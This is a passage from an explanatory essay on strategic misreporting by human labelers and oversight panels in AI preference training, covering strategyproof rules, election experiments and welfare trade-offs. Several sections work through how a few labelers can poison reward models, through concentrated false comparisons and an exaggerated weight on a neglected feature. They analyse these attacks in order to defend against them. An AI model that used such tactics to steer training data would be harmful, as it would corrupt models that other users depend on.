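The panel could, for example, draw two of the three options at random and take a majority vote between them. B would win two times in three and C once in three, and the members' grades for the winner would add up to 53 on average, compared with 46 under random dictatorship. But if all nine members came to prefer A, the draw would still exclude it a third of the time. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, only random dictatorship is strategyproof and also certain to choose an option that everyone ranks first. (The members' chances of being drawn need not be equal.)

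In 1978 he extended the analysis from rankings to other kinds of report, provided each person has a finite number of possible reports. The result therefore also applies to grades from 0 to 10.

### Voting question by question

More strategyproof rules are available for AI models if people's preferences have a simpler structure. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes, as in the examples with Ana and Ben, that a response's worth is a weighted sum of its features. Under this assumption, random dictatorship is only one of a family of strategyproof rules called voting by issues.

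The developer first obtains each labeler's weights, uses them to determine which option that labeler would choose in every two-option question users might ask, and counts these choices as votes. Any counting rule works if extra support never lowers an option's chance of winning and a unanimous choice always wins. Majority vote meets both conditions, and so does random dictatorship, which gives each option a chance equal to its share of the votes. Exaggerating doesn't help a labeler because the count ignores how strongly labelers prefer an option. The proof takes the reported weights as given and doesn't address errors in estimating them.

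Dana would no longer need her earlier lie, because Eli also prefers $b$, so it would win an honest majority vote. But $b$ is still worth one point less in total than $a$. The loss can be much greater when a few people care intensely and most care slightly. The paper proves that there is no limit on the share of attainable welfare that random dictatorship can lose.

The paper proves that a single model can give every labeler the same expected benefit as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so developers don't have to hold a draw for every question. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer longer answers and 40% prefer shorter ones. In half of the questions the two options differ by one page, and in the other half by three. Following a random labeler would produce the longer answer 60% of the time on both kinds of question. A single model with Bradley–Terry probabilities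 could choose it 54% of the time when the difference is one page and 62% when it is three. Both methods produce the same average length overall, so they are worth the same to every labeler. The developer has to know what mix of questions to expect. Ordinary pooled training reaches a similar result only when labelers answer without noise.

### Chance in an oversight decision

Randomness is easier to accept in a model that answers millions of minor questions than in one that must refuse dangerous requests. If 10% of labelers would answer a dangerous request and the model follows a randomly chosen labeler each time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. A majority vote on whether to answer each request avoids this and is still strategyproof.

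A panel that makes one important decision can't rely on averages. Random dictatorship gives the nine-member panel a 44% chance of releasing the system without limits, which five members consider the worst result. If the system then caused harm, the panel could explain only that it had drawn the name of someone who favored release. Meta's Oversight Board has to publish a rationale for each decision, and the outcome of a draw would not persuade the people affected. Supporters of lotteries can reply that every member gets an equal chance and nobody gains by lying, but this defends the procedure rather than the particular decision.

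The panel could limit the risk by first striking out any option that a majority ranks last. That would remove A and give B a 78% chance of winning the draw, since A's supporters rank B second. But the procedure would no longer be a random dictatorship, so Gibbard's theorem implies that a member would gain by misreporting under some set of opinions, perhaps by ranking a strong rival last to get it struck out.

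## How often evaluators misreport

Payments, adjustable weights and lotteries all have drawbacks for the organizer, and they are unnecessary if evaluators would report honestly without them. There are good reasons to expect that most paid labelers would.

### Why labelers may seldom misreport

Paid labelers work from guidelines and can lose their jobs for ignoring them. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT team tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Most labelers probably don't know how the developer will combine their answers. Each usually supplies only a small share of the data and may never use the finished model. By contrast, the two panel members who favor C (withhold) know the rule and roughly how their colleagues will vote, and they have to live with the decision.

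Labelers may not have a settled preference to misreport. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many then praised the response they had just rejected. One participant rejected a muddled answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised its accuracy.

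Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research to raise the same doubt. Converse (1964) found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had made up an opinion to be polite. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that labelers do something similar when a developer asks whether a response is harmful or politically neutral. They expect labelers to have firmer preferences when one response is plainly better.

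Wu's experiment is good evidence that most labelers have no plan to change the model, since someone who can't remember which response they just preferred is unlikely to have one. It is weak evidence about the few who might, because the participants had no stake in the outcome and may not have cared about the subjects of the responses. A labeler who badly wants a model to refuse questions about weapons would presumably notice if the page showed the opposite choice as theirs.

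### Which role gives a reason to misreport

The incentive to misreport also depends on what the developer wants from labelers. If labelers are meant to extend the designers' judgments, the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. They can also compare labelers' answers with their own to look for labelers who insert personal views.

Labelers who report on a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine, will usually want the same thing as the developer. Their reports about community opinion are less reliable, because a labeler who wants a stricter model has a reason to claim that most people would find a joke offensive, whether or not the labeler believes it.

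The incentive to misreport is strongest when labelers decide with some authority on the public's behalf. Coyne compares labelers in this role to a small legislature and recommends the role for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. People tend to have strong views on such questions. Labelers in this role might be asked whether the system should be unable to produce a given output, so they would know exactly how their answers would be used.

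Coyne also argues that developers shouldn't screen labelers in this role by their agreement with one another or with the designers, because disagreement is legitimate there. That seems right, but it leaves developers without the usual checks in the role where labelers have the most reason to misreport. The case that misreporting is rare is therefore strongest for routine judgments of quality, and gets weaker as developers ask the public to settle contested questions.

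Real projects don't always fit one role. Coyne describes a 2022 Anthropic project that let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few for very poor work. Workers could strongly favor their own views without breaking any instruction.

### Treating bad answers as noise

If misreports are rare and scattered, a developer can treat them like slips of the finger and fit a reward model that tolerates some wrong answers. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that a few answers are badly wrong and the rest are normal. Their method adds a penalty to the usual fit. A simple way to write it is to minimize

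$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(a_i)-r(b_i)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big],$$

where $a_i$ is the response that the labeler chose in comparison $i$, $b_i$ is the one they rejected, $\delta_i$ is a correction for that comparison, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the price of using it.

Without corrections, each answer's influence on the rewards equals the model's probability for the opposite answer. An answer with a probability of only 5% therefore has an influence of 0.95, so the least likely answers have the most influence. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, no answer can have an influence above 0.3, because beyond that point the fitting procedure corrects the answer instead of moving the rewards further. Answers with large corrections are the suspected errors.

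Bukharin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the method learns the true rewards as the data grow, provided that the number of bad answers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If the bad answers grow with the square root of the data, a developer with 10,000 comparisons has about 100 of them and a developer with a million has about 1,000, so their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if 1% of labelers always misreport, their share stays at 1% however much data the developer collects, and the guarantee no longer applies. (The method may still help. In their experiments on robotic control and text generation, it made rewards more robust to several kinds of corruption.)

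Another approach is to filter people instead of answers. *Users as Annotators* gives each user an attentiveness level $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and assumes that they choose the stronger model's response with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of the whole population that would choose it. A user with $\eta=0$ tosses a coin, and one with $\eta=1$ follows the population. Nobody in this model wants anything. Suppose $p$ is 0.7, and a user answers carefully except on one topic, which makes up 5% of their comparisons. There the user always picks the response that suits their cause, and it comes from the stronger model half the time. Overall, the user picks the stronger model 69% of the time, so the filter estimates their attentiveness at 0.95 and keeps them.

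Reward models can tolerate quite a lot of random error. Wu trained two of them on a public set of comparisons after flipping some of the answers at random, and measured the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses. For the smaller model, the gap halved when 16% of the answers were false, and for the larger one, when 33% were. Two dishonest labelers out of 40, supplying 5% of the answers, would shrink the gap much less if they lied at random.

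Strategic lies, though, tend to be concentrated on the comparisons the labeler wants to influence. Suppose 2,000 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons pit a cautious type of response against alternatives, and honest labelers prefer the cautious one in 1,200 of them. Labelers who want it to lose need only 201 false answers, or 0.2% of the data, to bring it below half. If the same 201 errors were scattered at random over the whole dataset, only about four would land on these comparisons.

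In Wu's experiments, the damage also depended on which pairs were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu was testing the effect of unstable preferences, but a strategic labeler has a reason to lie about close calls, since a false answer there looks like ordinary disagreement. Burying sometimes requires bolder lies. The two labelers who buried X had to claim they preferred Z, which everyone considered the worst response, and a developer who repeated that comparison might well notice.

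Even errors from honest confusion may not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data and found that this reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent people can also increase the influence of strategic labelers who lie consistently. If strategic labelers supply 5% of the answers and the developer discards a fifth of the data, all from other people, the strategic labelers' share rises to 6.25%.

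### Three-option elections in the laboratory

To measure misreporting, a researcher has to know what people really prefer. Laboratory experiments make this possible by paying participants according to which candidate wins. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, put 168 students into groups of 14 and gave each group these payoffs, which everyone could see.

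| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| Four | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| Six | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

This is a divided majority, like the one on the nine-member panel. If everyone votes honestly under the plurality rule, Blue wins with six votes, although eight of the 14 voters like it least. If Green's four supporters switch to Orange, Orange wins by 8 to 6 and each of them gets $1.20 instead of $0.30. Each group voted eight times with the same payoffs so that its members could learn from earlier results. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups. They ran 288 elections, a third each under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. In half of the sessions, a nonbinding poll came before each vote.

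Participants appeared to vote strategically. Under the plurality rule, usually only two candidates were in contention, as would happen if one half of the majority abandoned its favorite. Approval voting and the Borda count often produced close three-way races. Blue won occasionally under every rule, with or without polls. By the end of a series, most of a group's votes were consistent with a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium varied between groups.

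In a related experiment, polls significantly reduced how often the candidate opposed by the majority won (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993, *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*). The winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates came first on the poll and the ballot. Majority voters were evidently willing to use an arbitrary cue to coordinate.

People may also misreport in polls. In Forsythe (1990), *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Way Elections*, participants' votes generally didn't match their poll answers, although they matched more often under plurality. Some participants may have answered the poll strategically, and others may have changed their minds when they saw the results, but we can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

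Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count, and classified votes by how many steps ahead people reason. Someone might vote honestly, choose the best reply to honest voters, choose the best reply to people who do that, and so on. Best replies and honest votes were both most common under plurality, which is possible because the best reply is often to vote for one's favorite. The Borda count produced the most departures from honesty but the fewest best replies, so people were misreporting without gaining much. Approval voting came in between.

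*Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (Butler and Lin, 2020) reports that Bassi's experiment with New York University students suggests plurality is harder to manipulate than approval voting. This is awkward for supporters of approval voting, who recommend it partly because nobody has to abandon a favorite. But one experiment with students can't settle the question, especially since it is often unclear whether an approval ballot is honest.

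Other experiments suggest that people misreport when they can see how. Kube and Puppe, in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation of the Borda count, even among participants who knew they had better information than others about everyone's preferences. The rate rose significantly when participants also learned how the others had voted, which they could only guess from preferences. Kube and Puppe also found that concern about unequal payoffs hardly held people back.

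How often people vote strategically also depends on how hard the calculation is. In *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, the theory of rational voting predicted individual behavior very well in one-round and approval elections, but poorly in two-round elections, where voters have to think about who will reach the second round. When the strategy was too demanding, people used rules of thumb or voted honestly.

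### Voters whose favorite cannot win

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see votes but not voters' preferences. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites a proof by Degan and Merlo that any single set of votes is consistent with everyone having voted sincerely. A developer who has only labelers' answers faces much the same problem.

Germany's voting system offers a way around this problem because each voter casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats, so nearly everyone does best by voting for the party they prefer. The candidate vote helps elect a local representative under the plurality rule, which gives supporters of a hopeless candidate a reason to vote for a less preferred one who could win.

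Spenkuch compared list votes and candidate votes across precincts within the same district in 2005 and 2009, which holds the candidate's personal appeal constant. Suppose a party's list vote is 10 points higher in one precinct than in another. If all its supporters also vote for its local candidate, the candidate's share should be 10 points higher too. If the candidate has no chance of winning and the share is only 6.5 points higher, about 35% of the party's supporters have deserted its candidate.

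The estimate for hopeless candidates was about 35%, and it was robust to more than 25 definitions of a hopeless candidate. Voters who deserted these candidates tended to switch to a likely coalition partner of their own party. Desertion was more common where voters had an acceptable alternative, so it is hard to explain as carelessness or a wish to back the winner.

In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, a study of Japanese elections, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters chose someone other than their favorite. The rest considered the state of the race and found that their favorite was still the best choice. So roughly 1% to 4% of all voters misreported.

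The German and Japanese figures measure different things, because Spenkuch's 35% refers only to voters whose favorite had no chance. If one voter in ten were in that position, 35% of those voters would be 3.5% of the electorate, which is close to the Japanese figure. So misreports can be rare overall and still be common among people who have a reason to make them. For a panel that often faces three serious options, the rate among people with a reason to misreport is more useful.

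Surveys that ask people how they voted usually give very low estimates of strategic voting, but Spenkuch notes that the estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design. Asking labelers whether they misreport would probably be no more reliable.

Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* studies a German district that voted late in 2005 because a candidate had died. Voters already knew the results elsewhere, and a quirk in the seat formula meant that one party could gain a seat by getting fewer votes. From this election, Spenkuch estimated that at least 9% of voters were strategic.

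The 35% are not a fixed group of strategic voters. The same person may well compromise in one election and not in the next. Spenkuch's *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018) tested one theory in which voters care only about changing the result and another in which they enjoy supporting their favorite. Neither explained the main features of the German data, and voters didn't divide neatly into types.

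### What raises the rate

Of the factors that affect misreporting, information about other people's reports has the clearest experimental support, from both the polls and the Borda experiment. A stake in the result also matters, since Spenkuch's estimates were substantially larger in elections that people considered critical. Knowing the counting rule helps people misreport strategically only if they can work out how to use it, as the two-round elections showed.

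Theory predicts more misreporting in small groups, where one report is more likely to decide the outcome. Yet a single vote in a German parliamentary district almost never decides the result, and about a third of the voters whose favorite had no real chance still voted for someone else. They may have a habit of not wasting votes, or feel that they are acting together with others like them. Having little influence is therefore not enough to show that labelers will be honest.

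An oversight panel meets all of these conditions, because its members care about the decision, know the rule, hear one another's views and are few in number. Ordinary paid labelers meet almost none of them. Some other evaluators are more like panel members because they have a stake in the result. A skating judge may want a compatriot to win, a student graded on a curve benefits when classmates' work ranks lower, and an AI company's employees may be able to vote on a public leaderboard that ranks their own model. Labelers also become more like panel members when a developer recruits them for their political views or tells them that their answers will decide how the model behaves.

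None of this evidence shows how often paid labelers misreport. Wu's participants had nothing to gain by steering a model, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency, but a strategic labeler can be consistent. The election figures come from people who knew the voting rule and had a reason to care, so applying them to labelers would be guesswork.

### An experiment on labelers

An experiment could borrow the method of the laboratory elections. Researchers would ask labelers to compare responses of three types, X, Y and Z, and give each labeler a known order of preference by paying a bonus that depends on which type the trained model ends up favoring. If labelers with the order Y, X, Z buried X, researchers would see them choose Z over X.

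The researchers could then randomly assign which labelers learn how the developer fits the reward model, and which work in groups of five or groups of 100. A control group would see the same pairs and bonus table but receive a flat fee and know that their answers won't be used for training.

One answer per person wouldn't be enough to detect rare lying. Suppose honest labelers make a mistake on 16% of the comparisons between X and Z, and 1% of labelers always lie about them. The overall error rate would rise only to about 16.8%, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 30,000 labelers in each group. But if each labeler compared ten such pairs, only about 1 in 70,000 honest labelers would get eight or more wrong, so five consistent liars among 500 people would be easy to spot.

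Bonuses would show what labelers do when they have a reason to misreport, but not how often they have such a reason in ordinary work. To find that out, researchers could recruit people with real convictions about a contested topic, then tell a random half that their answers will train a model for public use and the other half that their answers are only for research. People who think their answers matter may take more care, which should reduce errors on all pairs. Extra errors only on the pairs where a lie would help their side would be much better evidence of strategy than a general change in the error rate.

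## How much harm misreporting does and what preventing it costs

Misreporting sometimes leaves a group better off. When the two panel members who favor C (withhold) vote for B (release with limits) to stop A (release), the total of all members' true grades for the winner rises from 40 to 62. An organizer who kept the plurality rule but stopped those two from voting strategically would have made the panel worse off.

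### When strategy helps the group

Other misreports on the same panel lower the total.

| Rule | Honest winner (total of true grades) | Misreport | New winner (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A (40) | C's two supporters vote for B | B (62) |
| Plurality | A (40) | B's three supporters vote for C | C (35) |
| Borda count | B (62) | A's four supporters rank C above B | C (35) |
| Added scores | B (62) | A's four supporters score B at 0 | A (40) |

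Misreporting helped only where honest reports had led to a poor choice. B has the highest total, so if a rule already picks B from honest reports, any change of winner lowers the total. Misreporting therefore has more opportunity to improve the total under the plurality rule, which uses little of the information about members' preferences, than under rules that use more of it.

Even when strategy helps others, it does so partly by luck. If A's supporters had graded B at 0 instead of 6, C's two supporters would have gained just as much by switching to B, but the panel's total would have fallen from 40 to 38.

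The group's gain can also be small even when the people who switch gain a lot. In the laboratory elections with candidates called Orange, Green and Blue, Green's supporters could quadruple their payoff by helping Orange beat Blue. But the 14 voters together earned only $1 more when Orange won ($14.80) than when Blue won ($13.80), because Orange's win left Blue's six supporters $1.30 worse off each.

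Strategic voting may also affect which options people put forward. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, simulated thousands of elections and slightly changed some voters' opinion of one candidate to see whether the winner changed, which shows which voters a candidate gains most by persuading. Under plurality, a candidate gains nothing by becoming more popular with someone who will still vote for a rival, but under some rules based on head-to-head majorities, moving from third to second on that person's ballot can be as valuable as moving from second to first on someone else's. In the simulations, head-to-head rules and a method that holds a runoff between the two highest-scoring candidates gave candidates the most balanced incentives to appeal to all voters. Strategic voting narrowed the differences between rules. Ogren measured candidates' incentives, not voters' welfare,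 but the result suggests that an organizer who chooses a rule for its effects under honest voting may get only part of the benefit if people vote strategically.

### One labeler against all the others

Misreporting can do much more harm in AI feedback than in any of the panel cases. In the worst known case, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy nearly all social welfare when a developer estimates each labeler's rewards and adds them up.

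Suppose nine of ten labelers care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The tenth cares only about whether a response mentions a favorite charity and gives that a weight of 1. Nobody cares about formatting. The developer accepts weights up to 9 and must choose between two responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Charity | Formatting | True total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
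| $b$ | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the developer chooses $a$. If the tenth labeler instead answers as if only formatting mattered, with a weight of 9, the reported total for $b$ rises to 90.9 and the developer chooses $b$. The tenth labeler gains 0.1, and the other nine lose a total of 90.

The lie works because nobody has an opinion on the feature it concerns, so no honest report offsets it. When Ana pretended to dislike warmth, by contrast, Ben's honest liking for it still counted against her.

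In the general version, a labeler's weights can have a total length of at most $B$ and a response's features a length of at most $L$. The honest labelers each give the useful feature a weight of $B/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of labelers, so the best response is worth almost $BL$ to them in total. After the lie, the chosen response is worth only $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as one likes. (The proof adds up the labelers' worth, although the paper defines social welfare as an average. On the average scale, the loss is nearly $BL/k$, but the share of welfare lost is the same.)

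The lie in this example works only if the honest labelers report mild preferences while the liar claims the strongest one allowed. If the nine had given accuracy a weight of 9, $a$ would have been worth 810 and the lie would have failed. A developer could also stop the lie by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but would lose real information about who cares most. The lie also requires a response like $b$, with perfect formatting and no accuracy, to be among the options, and a developer could remove most such responses with a simple quality check.

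The lie is also much weaker against ordinary pooled training, at least under the assumptions of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If each labeler supplies a fixed share $\lambda_n$ of the answers to every question, the pooled model's effect is

$$\psi=\sum_n\lambda_n\psi_n,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the effect of a model trained on labeler $n$'s answers alone. A labeler who supplies 10% of the answers therefore controls only that 10% of the average, whatever they claim. This limit no longer holds if the developer pushes the model toward the single highest-scoring response, as in the burying example.

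### What strategyproofness can cost

Ruling out every profitable misreport can reduce social welfare almost as much as misreporting itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof training method achieves, for some preferences, no more than about $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare. The proof turns the training problem into an election.

1. *Give every option its own feature.* Training the model then amounts to choosing an option. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at $1-\delta$, and the $j$-th of $m$ options at $\delta(m-j)$ from third place down. Since $\delta$ is tiny, only the first two choices are worth much.
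2. *Treat the training method as a voting rule.* These values can represent any ranking. If no labeler can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying to the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule without chance must then either always follow one fixed labeler or have at most two possible winners.
3. *Give the dictator unusual tastes.* Suppose the dictator ranks X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The rule chooses X, which is worth 1 in total, although Y is worth $k-\delta$.
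4. *Make the two possible winners unpopular.* If only two options can win, suppose all the labelers put two other options at the top. The rule then chooses something worth almost nothing to anyone.

A lottery doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose nine people each have a different favorite, worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, and all value the same compromise at 9.9. The compromise is worth 89.1 in total, but random dictatorship, which picks the favorite of one person drawn at random, never chooses it because it is nobody's favorite. The option it does choose is worth 10 in total, about 11% as much.

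Gibbard's theorem on lotteries also allows rules that choose between two fixed options, and the compromise might be one of the two. The proof therefore adds $K$ possible compromises. The organizer has to fix the pairs without knowing which compromise people will like, so at least one of the $K$ has at most a $2/K$ chance of winning through these rules, which is negligible when $K$ is large.

If each labeler's favorite is worth 1, the average welfare lost in these cases is about $(k-1)/k$, which is 89% with nine labelers and 97.5% with 40. The theorem shows that a strategyproof method can be forced to lose this much, not that it normally does. Kleine Buening and colleagues made this clearer by adding "in the worst case" to the abstract of the conference version.

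### What the worst cases leave out

A developer can't determine from these two results which kind of method to choose. Either kind can lose nearly everything, an unprotected method because of one liar and a strategyproof method even when nobody lies. Neither result shows how often the preferences that cause these losses occur.

The case against strategyproof methods depends on there being a compromise that everyone finds almost perfect but nobody ranks first, while each person's favorite is worthless to the rest. On the nine-member panel, B is a good compromise, but three members also rank it first. Random dictatorship gives an average total of 46 there, or 75% of the best possible 62, far above the one ninth that the theorem allows.

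If nobody values any outcome below 0, random dictatorship among $k$ people guarantees an expected total value of at least $1/k$ of the highest total any option offers. Each person has a $1/k$ chance of being drawn and getting their favorite, which is worth at least as much to them as the option with the highest total. Adding this up over everyone gives the guarantee. A method open to the formatting lie has no such guarantee, but with 40 labelers the guaranteed share is only 2.5%, which is a weak reason to adopt a lottery.

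Percentages of welfare also depend on what counts as zero. If the panel picked one of its three options at random, with equal chances, the average total would be 45.7. Random dictatorship improves on that by 0.6, while choosing B improves on it by 16.3. Relative to a random pick, random dictatorship achieves only 3% of the possible gain, although it achieves 75% of B's total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures welfare relative to a coin toss, so a decision can be worth less than zero to someone. This is why random dictatorship has no guaranteed share of attainable welfare in that paper.

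The $1/k$ theorem also doesn't apply where a developer can adjust each feature independently, as the median method assumes.

### Losses on real preferences

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports average losses for random dictatorship, using data from real people who chose which patient should receive a kidney, which organization should receive donated food, which AI response was better, or which group a self-driving car should spare. The food data came from 19 people with a stake in a food-rescue program, and the AI data came from 2,387 annotators.

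For each person, the researchers fitted weights for features such as a patient's years on the waiting list. They then calculated the best possible total and the total under a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance.

| Decision | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | New choices that the fitted weights predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
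| AI responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, so a split of 83% to 17% has a margin of 0.66. Losses are smaller where people agree more, because a randomly drawn person is then less likely to go against the majority.

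If the majority always preferred the option with the higher total and every question mattered equally, random dictatorship would lose 34% on kidney allocation. It would choose the worse option 17% of the time, and each such choice loses twice as much as a coin toss. The measured loss is less than half of that. In the other three settings, the measured losses are also below the corresponding figures, so people must agree more on the questions where more is at stake.

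Random dictatorship would lose far more if people's preferences had nothing in common. Suppose each person's preference between two options is an independent draw from a bell curve centered on indifference. A randomly drawn person's choice then helps, on average, only that person, so random dictatorship among $k$ people achieves $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the possible gain over a coin toss. With 2,387 people, that is about 2%, whereas with the real annotators it achieved 74%.

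A majority vote would do much better in this artificial case, achieving about 80% of the possible gain in a large group. It is also strategyproof under the paper's assumptions, but the paper's comparison doesn't include it. The figures in the table may therefore overstate how much must be lost to prevent misreporting, except where a minority cares much more than everyone else.

The trolley figure is the least reliable of the four. The fitted weights predicted new choices correctly only 60% of the time, and they did worse than a coin toss on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Errors in the weights look like disagreement between people, so they probably inflate the loss. The kidney figure is more believable. Nearly a quarter of the kidney comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people answered only 6.9% of these inconsistently.

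All four figures also depend on the questionable assumption that consistent answers indicate strong preferences. A person who agonizes over a kidney decision because it matters so much, and so answers inconsistently, would count for less in the total.

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. On the AI data, some annotators were worse off than they would have been under a coin toss, whether the model maximized total welfare, followed ordinary pooled training or reproduced random dictatorship. When people's choices were nearly free of noise, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly.

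The researchers also tested a rule that maximizes total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. This removed the worst individual results but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. The rule in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so people have a reason to exaggerate how badly they would do, as Ana did under MaxMin-RLHF. A developer who wants to protect minorities may therefore have to accept more opportunities for misreporting.

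### Weighing one loss against the other

Preventing misreports is worthwhile if it does less harm than the misreports would. When the nine-member panel adds scores, exaggeration by A's supporters can lower the total from 62 to 40. Random dictatorship gives an average total of 46, so the panel would do better with it only if the exaggeration succeeded more than 72% of the time.

Using the median would protect this panel from misreporting without lowering the total, but with the Pell Grant preferences it would lower the total even if everyone reported honestly.

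For the AI responses, random dictatorship loses 26% of the possible gain over a coin toss. If the questions mattered equally and each successful misreport reduced the model's choice on a question to a coin toss, random dictatorship would be worth using only if misreports would otherwise succeed on more than 26% of questions. If each misreport instead reversed the best choice, the threshold would be 13%. Nobody has measured how often paid labelers try to misreport, but the example of the one labeler who gained from the formatting lie suggests that even a few liars could do significant damage.

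Researchers could use the same preferences to measure the welfare lost to misreporting and the welfare lost by preventing it. They could take the fitted weights from the AI data, let 1%, 5% or 35% of annotators misreport, and recalculate welfare under each training method. The 35% is the rate of misreporting among German voters whose favorite had no chance of winning, and experiments with labelers could provide a better figure. The simulated annotators should know only what real ones might know, because giving them perfect information would exaggerate the harm. Comparing the results with those of majority voting, the median and random dictatorship would show how much protection a developer can get for a small loss of welfare.

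Average losses are less useful for an oversight panel, which makes few decisions. Its organizer needs to know how often a rule produces the worst decisions, both when members are honest and when they aren't. A rule with a slightly worse average could be the better choice if it produces those decisions less often.
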